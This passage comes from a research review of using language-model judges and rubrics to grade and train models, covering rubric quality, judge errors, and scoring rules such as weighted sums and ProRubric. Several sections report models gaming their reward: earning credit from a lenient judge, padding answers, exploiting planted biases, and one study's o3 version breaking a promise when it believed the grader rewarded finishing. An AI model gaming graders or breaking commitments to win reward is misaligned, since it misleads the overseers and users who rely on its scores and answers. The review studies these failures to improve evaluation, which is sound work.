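| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from writing its own rubric, but the five models that started above 50% gained less than five points from writing theirs. A rubric written by people added another 22 to 28 points for every model, so having the right criteria evidently mattered much more than just having a list of them.

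Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models' own criteria covered between 26% and 54% of what people had listed, and more than half of the models' criteria matched nothing on the human list. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic under whatever rate the response had assumed, so the judge preferred a response that invented a 3% rate over one that asked for the rate.

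Adding criteria helped only when people had written them. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 75.4% with two human-written criteria per pair to 85.3% with eight, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.0% with four generated rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

The gap between human and generated rubrics is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs on which judges tend to fail. The people who wrote the rubrics may also have shared the tastes of the people who chose the preferred responses. Even good criteria didn't remove every error. In some pairs both responses met every criterion, so the judge had to choose on grounds outside the rubric.

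### Whether to split the rubric up

Even with good criteria, scoring them one at a time may not be best. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, written for the American research organisation RAND by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared several ways of using a rubric. In the simplest, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark. In another, a model broke the rubric into smaller criteria, the judge scored each one, and a weighted formula combined the scores. The researchers measured how far the results were from experts' marks, as a percentage of the marking scale.

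The whole rubric gave a lower average error for all five models on both of the tests that allowed this comparison. On school essays the difference could be tiny, with GPT-4.1 off by 13.4% using the whole rubric and 13.6% using the split one. On the other test, where judges decided how far a model had gone along with a harmful request, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the whole rubric and 23.5% with the split one. That task is close to a single yes-or-no decision, and dividing it into nine smaller questions may have obscured the answer. Dev and colleagues suspect another cause, that the artificial examples they used to tune the weights didn't resemble the real ones closely enough.

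Their most prominent result, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, comes from comparing the whole-rubric method with weaker grading models that also used the whole rubric, so it doesn't measure how much splitting the rubric increases error.

Splitting did help some smaller models when the criteria were specific facts. In a biology test, each question came with a list of up to 22 points that the answer should contain. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked the points one by one. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Larger models can apparently handle a long list at once, so separate checks help them less. All the models in this study are old by now, and newer ones may benefit even less from splitting.

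A checklist may also be unnecessary for answers that are easy to judge. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had each judge evaluate a response ten times without a checklist, and added one only if the verdicts varied. They tested 48 combinations of eight judges and six ways of generating checklists. Selective use made a significant difference in 20 of them when judges picked the better of two responses, but in none when judges scored a response from 1 to 5.

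They also removed criteria one at a time to see which did harm. In checklists that had made a small judge agree less with people, about 40% of the criteria lowered agreement, usually slightly. But when the researchers read a sample of these harmful criteria, they found more than 85% of them reasonable. The problem may have been the human marks. On the marking task, the experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.35 for the easier prompts and 0.52 for the harder ones, and a judge that follows sensible criteria can't agree closely with people who disagree among themselves.

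Finer grades also reduce agreement with human graders. When Deng and colleagues asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect, the model matched the human label 76% of the time. With five labels, including "partially correct" and "irrelevant", it matched 57% of the time. Some decline is inevitable when there are more ways to be wrong, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model most often confused correct answers with partially correct ones. The experiment increased the number of possible grades, not the number of criteria, so it supports yes-or-no verdicts but doesn't show how many a rubric should contain.

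### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Even when a rubric score tracks correct answers mainly because the grader has a reference answer, grading only the final answer is usually not enough. People usually test a model on problems with known answers to learn how it will do on problems without them, and a correct answer reached by a bad method is poor evidence of that. If developers train a model on the grade, they may also reward the bad method.

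In a sample of about 1,000 solutions by a model with 8 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that 194 of the 388 solutions with the correct answer contained at least one step that a model judge considered wrong. In the incorrect solutions, half of the steps were right. Grading only the final answer would treat all the steps in a solution as equally good or equally bad.

Mang and colleagues give an example of a wrong method leading to the right answer. A problem asks for every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a complicated equation for all positive whole numbers. The model tries two pairs, which fail. It then tries f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without explaining where they came from, checks that they work for n = 1, and declares them the only solution. That answer is correct, but the model hasn't shown that the pair works for other numbers or that no other pair does.

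Such cases inflated the small model's results on AIME 2024. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but it solved only 26.7% with sound reasoning.

Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the rubrics for their remedy. The rubrics required a solution to check its conditions (for instance, that it never divides by zero) and connect each step to the next, but accepted any valid method. They then trained a small model to score solutions against these rubrics from 0 to 10. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2% had reached the answer by unsound reasoning, compared with 17.6% of those it scored 10. The score is clearly informative, but full marks don't guarantee that the reasoning is sound.

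The rubric-based grader scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that balances how many flaws a grader catches against how often it raises a false alarm. A similar model that had only a general list of the six faults scored 0.55. The rubrics may not explain the whole difference, because the better grader had also learned from thousands of scores given by Gemini, and Mang and colleagues say they can't fully separate the two effects. Training against the rubrics also increased errors that made no difference to the final answer, from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote out more of its working.

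### Why another study found almost none

In mathematics, by contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model they tested. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the models' solutions with reference solutions for MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They attribute the result to the large number of possible answers to a mathematics problem, which makes a model unlikely to reach the right one through faulty reasoning.

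They contrast this with models that judge which of two responses is better, where a blind guess is right half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the response that people preferred, its stated reasons were flawed in 26% of cases. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained as a judge. In one example, a judge correctly preferred the better of two accounts of the French Revolution, but it praised that account's structure and described both as factually correct. A human reader had rejected the other account for its historical errors. These percentages depend on a strict standard. Wang and colleagues counted reasons as flawed if they didn't sufficiently match the main points of a human critique, so a true but minor objection could count as flawed.

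The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. In Mang and colleagues' test without written reasoning, the model's 64 most likely answers included the right one for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The model therefore had some information about the answer, perhaps from memory, before it wrote a derivation. A wide range of possible answers makes random guesses unlikely to succeed, but a model that already has information about the answer can still guess correctly much more often.

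Difficulty probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning in 1% of its attempts. If it solves 90% of easy problems properly, only about one in 90 of its correct answers is unsound. If it solves 5% of hard problems properly, one in six is unsound. The model in Mang and colleagues' study solved fewer than 20% of the harder competition problems on a first attempt. MATH-500 is considerably easier than AIME, so most correct answers there should come from sound reasoning.

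Mang and colleagues gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem, which allows many chances for a lucky success, so the AIME figures are weak evidence of how often a typical correct answer is unsound. They also defined soundness strictly. The most common fault in their sample was failing to check conditions, such as dividing by x without first ruling out x = 0, when the omission turned out to be harmless. A judge comparing the same solution with a reference might well pass it. Their model had also learned only from whether its final answers were correct, which could have strengthened any shortcuts it had.

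Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. But both results fit the explanation that a correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning only when the model has no easier way to reach it. Checking the answer may be enough on problems that a model usually solves. The reasoning should be checked more closely on hard problems whose answers the model may have seen, and on any question with few possible answers. A rubric's yes-or-no criteria also have few possible answers, so a judge can give the right verdict for a bad reason, and comparing its verdicts with a human's would not reveal this.

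## How can training raise the rubric score while answers get worse?

A bad answer can get a good rubric score in two ways. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the judge may apply every criterion correctly but the rubric doesn't cover the answer's faults. Training to raise the score can make both kinds of answer more common. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment that measures the two failures separately.

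The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject they ran the training twice and changed only the judge, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, which is much more expensive to run, as the strong one. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades weren't used in training, so any gap between its scores and the training judge's scores comes from differences between the judges.

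Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreed with the panel | Gave credit the panel refused | Refused credit the panel gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
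| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

### Credit for what isn't there

With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply in both medicine and science. The panel's score for the medical answers rose much less, from 24.6% to 37.9%, and then slipped to 36.0%. In science it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and levelled off. So the model improved at first, but the later gains appeared only in the weak judge's scores. With the strong judge, the training and panel scores rose together.

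To find out how much of the apparent progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria for which it had just begun to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

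Suppose that between two saved copies of the model, the training judge starts to credit five criteria, with weights of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2. All three panel judges reject the criterion worth 2 and one of those worth 4, so the exploitation rate is 6/20, or 30%. Two of the three also reject a criterion worth 5, but it doesn't count because the rejection must be unanimous. Under a majority rule, the rate would be 11/20, or 55%.

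Even by this strict definition, the rate under the weak judge rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the newest credit was for things that no panel judge could find in the answer. Under the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The rate covers only the newest credit, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the whole score was false. Some of the rise would occur even if the judge made mistakes equally often throughout, because genuine improvements become scarcer as training continues and so make up less of the new credit. But the pattern also held in versions of Qwen2.5 two and four times the size of the smallest model, where the medical rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

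HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, provides a separate check. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. On this measure, training with the weak judge went on too long but was still much better than no training.

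All of this assumes that the panel is a better judge than the ones it checks. Mahmoud and colleagues tested that on a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts. They measured agreement with the experts using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a perfect score of 100. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts therefore agreed more with the panel than with the weak judge, but just as much with the strong judge. When the strong judge gives credit that the panel doesn't, this test can't show which is right, so some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes.

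### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit but no one on the panel did. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each case, and the descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Advises taking the tablets with food and avoiding alcohol | Advice to take the tablets with food |
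| Filling in something the answer leaves unsaid | 34.6% | Warns that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys | Advice that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen |
| Accepting the right topic in place of the right claim | 29.4% | States that a shingles rash usually appears on one side of the body | A statement that shingles causes a painful rash |

A busy human examiner might make any of these mistakes, since each is a generous reading of the answer. The judges' instructions ruled out the first by explicitly requiring answers to meet every part of a criterion. Splitting compound criteria, as *Rubricon* advises, should prevent many mistakes of that kind but would do little about the other two.

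The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these errors come from the task of checking criteria rather than from one model's blind spots. That seems plausible, but GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and its instructions were to explain why the training judge "was fooled", with no option to decide that the training judge was right.

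The weak judge gave two to four times as much undeserved credit as the strong one on the untrained model's answers, and about seven times as much during training. The two comparisons use slightly different definitions of undeserved credit, but the increase is what one would expect if training favoured answers that the weak judge misread.

### Errors that training can find

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders and concluded that the harm a grader does in training depends more on the kind of errors it makes than on its error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, because the model can't do anything to attract undeserved credit. In one of the studies, reversing the grade on 40% of mathematics questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word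 "python", and the share of problems the model solved on a first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Random errors can also do harm, as when a different model collapsed after 30% of the grades were wrong. Both experiments used tasks with definite answers, where a rubric wasn't needed, but they help explain Mahmoud and colleagues' results because a judge that accepts the right topic in place of the right claim makes a predictable error. A model can earn that credit repeatedly by mentioning more topics.

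Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that models learn to exploit such errors during training, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They biased the rubric score by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Because they had added the bias themselves, they could compare the score with and without it. They tested four biases on both instruction-following tasks and health questions. In six of these eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell.

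The damage from planted biases varied by task and by bias. On health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8% on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4%. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%, while the other two biases the model exploited left it slightly better than before training. On instruction following, all three exploited biases left it worse than before training. The model seemed to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. On instruction following, it was exploiting the favoured words, which had been slightly more common in good answers, by step 116, but took until step 478 to exploit self-praise, which had been more common in bad ones. Six cases are too few to establish this pattern, and a fixed bonus is easier to find than the scattered mistakes of a real judge.

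Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found a split between a weak and a strong judge in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained newer Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, although training continued to step 600. In science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that was only stricter by a constant amount would give lower scores throughout, but its scores wouldn't fall while the other judge's rose. This isn't a fully independent replication, because both studies come from Scale AI, share an author and use the same weak judge.

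Some models seem to learn about the grader, although none of these results requires a model to know that one exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a grader out of habit, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward. The researchers trained some copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and other copies on documents in which the two preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to promise not to use a tool that it needed for a coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*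 (2026), reports that a late version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both versions came from a single training run and had received no safety training, and most of the study's tasks were short coding problems. The results make it risky to assume that good behaviour under a known rubric will continue without one, though they don't show that models trained on rubrics become reward-seeking.

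### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Running a panel of expensive judges throughout training often isn't practical, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble that needs no other judge. They call it the self-internalization gap. The model first sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 questions. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds the words of those answers, both with the rubric in view and without it:

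gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the model gives each word a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If the probability without the rubric later rises to 0.45, the gap narrows to −0.11. A gap near zero means the model would write much the same answers with or without the rubric.

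In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, both reached their best point partway through training, within 100 steps of each other, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop. But the benefit was small in the medical runs with the weak judge. Stopping where that judge's score was highest would have left the panel's score 0.45 to 1.81 points below its best, depending on model size, while using the gap would have left it at most 0.13 points below.

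When the untrained medical model could see the rubric, the panel scored its answers at 75%. After training with the weak judge, its best score without seeing the rubric was 38%. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it was shown them, but training taught it only part of what the rubrics required.

A narrowing gap shows that the model is learning to meet the rubric's criteria, which doesn't necessarily make its answers better. If the rubric doesn't cover a fault, even an answer written with the rubric in view can have that fault, and the gap will still narrow.

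### Faults outside the rubric

To study omissions in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On 304 of the 432 questions where neither comparison ended in a tie, removing the rubric reversed the panel's preference from the trained model to the untrained one.

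The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were more complete and worse in every other respect. They were also nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters instead of 2,086.

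A stronger judge reduced this problem but did not remove it. Across the four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in science with the strong judge, where the rating fell least, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

The rubrics' weights may explain why completeness was the only gain. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither group. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while that of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

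With these weights, the score hardly depends on avoiding faults. Improvement on presence criteria raised the total by about 13 points (0.902 × 14.9), while decline on absence criteria lowered it by about 0.2 (0.086 × 2.0). Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, that would have taken only about 4 points off its starting score, and the total would still have been much higher than before training.

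### Why faults are harder to list than contents

A rubric writer can take criteria from a good answer. If the answer mentions four side effects and a dose, those can become five criteria. The writer can't collect faults this way, because they will appear in answers that no one has written yet. An answer about a drug could give any of countless wrong doses, cite invented studies, include irrelevant sections or express misplaced confidence. Training also changes the model's answers, so a list based on the untrained model's faults goes out of date.

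Presence criteria do check some facts. Nearly half the weight in these rubrics went to specific statements, such as the fact that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and an answer that says the opposite should fail. But each criterion checks only its own fact. A model can state that fact correctly, add ten claims that aren't in the rubric, and lose no points if three of them are false.

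Some of the rubrics included the obvious solution, a general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements". Criteria like this carried 3.6% of the weight, and the share of them that answers met rose slightly in training, from 36.2% to 39.1%, even as the ratings for factual correctness fell. The yes-or-no verdict may partly explain the discrepancy. An answer with one error fails just as an answer with six does, so further errors don't lower the score on that criterion. The judge also has to find the errors without an answer key.

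Mahmoud and colleagues looked for signs that pursuing presence criteria leads to longer and less accurate answers. They compared answers to the same questions across eight saved copies of the model, because hard questions tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which hides the relationship in comparisons between different questions. Within a question, the share of presence criteria met correlated with length (0.53), the number of factual claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). Absence criteria had no relation to length.

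These correlations are weak evidence of cause, because any two things that rise during training will correlate across saved copies of a model, even if neither causes the other. The share of claims that were wrong also had no relation to presence criteria (−0.01), so the longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. The extra errors can still harm a reader who acts on one, but individual claims don't seem to have become less reliable. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal mechanism. A direct test would be to retrain the same model with more weight on absence criteria.

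Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Training raised the HealthBench score from 21.2% to 30.8%, while the overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. They see the smaller effect as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall in the rating, because the trained models were the same and the judges giving the rating saw no rubric. The difference must come from the questions, perhaps because the trained model wrote shorter answers to them, averaging 3,444 characters.

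Another possible explanation for the whole pattern is the weighted sum rather than the choice of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues this for medical consultations, where training raised rubric coverage but left answers less appropriate than the untrained model's. That comparison used physicians' criteria that the training hadn't used, so the evidence for a decline doesn't come only from judges without rubrics.

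### Whether rubric-free judges deserve the last word

The claim that answers got worse in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment rests mainly on the panel's verdicts without a rubric, but the judges still had criteria. They were instructed to rate five qualities, including conciseness, before giving an overall mark, and to score an answer listing many items with several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable, but it penalizes almost exactly the fault that the researchers suspected. The experiment therefore compares a detailed rubric for each question with a short general one, and the size of the disagreement probably depends on how the general one is worded.

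Nor do three judges amount to three independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent votes that a group of judges is worth is roughly

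independent votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

which gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Mahmoud and colleagues used different models, so the exact figure may not apply to their panel. But in their own test against human experts, the panel's unanimous verdict agreed with the experts no better than its individual members did. They describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound because it requires all three judges to reject a criterion, and shared errors make that less certain.

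There are still good reasons to take the rubric-free verdicts seriously. Model judges usually favour long answers, but here they preferred the short ones. Their instructions may have contributed to that preference. All three judges also agreed on the direction of the change in overall quality. Most importantly, the model had never trained against these verdicts, so it had no chance to learn what would skew them.

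That advantage would disappear if developers trained on rubric-free verdicts instead, since an overall verdict is useful as a check largely because no one is optimising for it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that gave a single overall mark. Some of those models learned to write misleading answers that also won high marks from a much stronger judge and did well on a popular benchmark.

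Human readers are a better standard, and in one large study they favoured the model trained on rubrics. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had drawn from published papers. They asked 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with the untrained model's for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, and they preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments. All three preferred the trained model's plan in 31 pairs and the untrained model's in two.

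Two precautions may explain much of the difference from Mahmoud and colleagues' result. Goel and colleagues limited each plan to 750 words, because early experiments produced much longer ones, and they used the model from training step 100. After about step 120, the training judge's score kept rising but a stronger judge's didn't. Even so, the experts' detailed ratings showed a milder form of the same trade-off. They preferred the trained model's plans for meeting the stated requirements (77%) and for soundness (73%), but chose them less than half the time for clarity (44%) and feasibility (36%).

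## Can minor points make up for missing the decision that matters?

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has ten criteria. One covers the decision that matters, telling the user to call an ambulance, and is worth 10 points. The other nine are minor, such as explaining what a cardiologist does, and are worth 5 points each. Answer A tells the user to call an ambulance and meets four of the minor criteria, so it earns 30 of the 55 points. Answer B meets all nine minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance, and it earns 45.

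Answer B wins because a weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that points earned on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. This happens even though the rubric covers everything important and the judge made no mistakes. Compensation is also why an answer with a dangerous dose of bicarbonate can score 77%, and why some residents who made serious errors inserting a catheter scored at least 80%.

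Giving the decision a higher weight can prevent this. Answer A overtakes answer B once the ambulance advice is worth more than 25 points. But to guarantee that every answer with the advice beats every answer without it, the advice must be worth more than 45 points, the total for everything else.

### Counting only complete groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a different rule, called ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria if the answer meets all of them, and nothing otherwise:

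group points = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

One failed criterion makes its group's product 0. The groups' points are then added together. In the chest pain example, the result depends on how the model groups the criteria.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 30 | 45 |
| Decision grouped with A's four minor points, other five in a second group | 30 | 25 |
| Decision grouped with two of A's minor points, other seven in a second group | 20 | 35 |

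In the last row, answer A makes only two of the seven minor points in the group, so it gets nothing for them. Answer B makes all seven and wins, even though it never mentions an ambulance. Grouping therefore makes it harder for minor points to make up for a missing decision, but they still can, because one complete group can outweigh another.

Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the score in training. Suppose a model gives the ambulance advice 20% of the time and makes each minor point 90% of the time, independently. Under the weighted sum, giving the advice 10 percentage points more often adds 1 point to the average score, and the same improvement on a minor point adds 0.5. With the grouping in the last row, the advice adds 1.62 points and each minor point grouped with it adds 0.36. But each of the seven minor points in the other group adds 1.86, because the model usually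 completes the rest of that group. A poor grouping can therefore reward improvements on some minor points more than the weighted sum does.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

The researchers tested the weighted sum by training Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions whose rubrics had roughly 30 criteria each. They measured the results with two sets of criteria from HealthBench, which was not the source of the training rubrics. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria, agreed on by physicians, for judging whether the response gets the decision right for the user, for instance by clearly stating an emergency referral.

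Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model twice the size showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps. Most of the drop in appropriateness had happened by step 50 of 300.

One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The trained model's 10,890-character reply failed both of the physicians' criteria. One was to avoid burying an emergency referral in verbose text, and the other was to ask for missing information or explain what to do in each likely situation. A model trained with ProRubric met both in 5,277 characters.

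Appropriateness fell under all three judges, but the size of the fall depended heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, agrees with physicians about as much as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure), but does worse on complex responses. Under a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8, while under GPT-5.6-luna it fell from 33.7 to 14.4. Without any rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%.

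### Testing the reward before training

If a weighted sum rewards padding, the effect should be visible without training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, making one kind of edit at a time, and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
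| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing shouldn't affect quality, so score changes of about one point are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the score by far more than that, while deleting the key advice lowers it by no more than about one point. If the two effects add up, an answer that drops the advice and names one more item gains about six points.

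The researchers explain this by comparing how many points each criterion is worth with how hard it is to meet. A correct decision about urgency may be worth as many points as a reminder to drink water, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model can't reliably do. Maximizing the score therefore gives little reason to work on the decision first.

Grouping nearly eliminated the reward for naming items, but deleting the key advice still didn't lower the score much, possibly because the untrained model's answers often failed the group containing that advice anyway and so had no points to lose there. The test is therefore good evidence that the weighted sum rewards padding, but weaker evidence that grouping penalizes leaving out the decision.

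ProRubric penalizes the needless test because each group of criteria has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. Delaying urgent care is one such condition. A language model rewrites each group as a short description ending with this clause, and the judge reads the description and gives one verdict for the whole group.

### Which explanations survive

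The trained model's answers were almost four times as long as the untrained model's, so length was an obvious possible explanation. The researchers tested this and several others by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
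| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

The lower limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the result doesn't show that length is harmless.

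Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, which were 13.5% of the total, and gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have carried only about 38% of the positive weight after these changes, so the other criteria could still outweigh them.

To test the data, the researchers trained a model to imitate the example answers released with the rubrics. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, and it did about as well as ProRubric on HealthBench's detailed criteria. The people who released the answers had picked the best of six by rubric score, so choosing among existing answers by rubric evidently did no harm here. But imitation and reinforcement learning differ in many ways, and a stronger model may have written the answers, so this control can't isolate the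 effect of the weighted sum.

The control for the judge has a bigger gap, because the researchers changed the judge that measured the results but always trained with the same one. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed the untrained model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training on the weighted sum, this share was about 45%. The model may therefore have learned to exploit a lenient judge as well as the sum.

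The strongest penalty for drifting from the untrained model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little. Combining a milder penalty with ProRubric balanced the two better, with coverage of 30.5 and appropriateness of 48.0.

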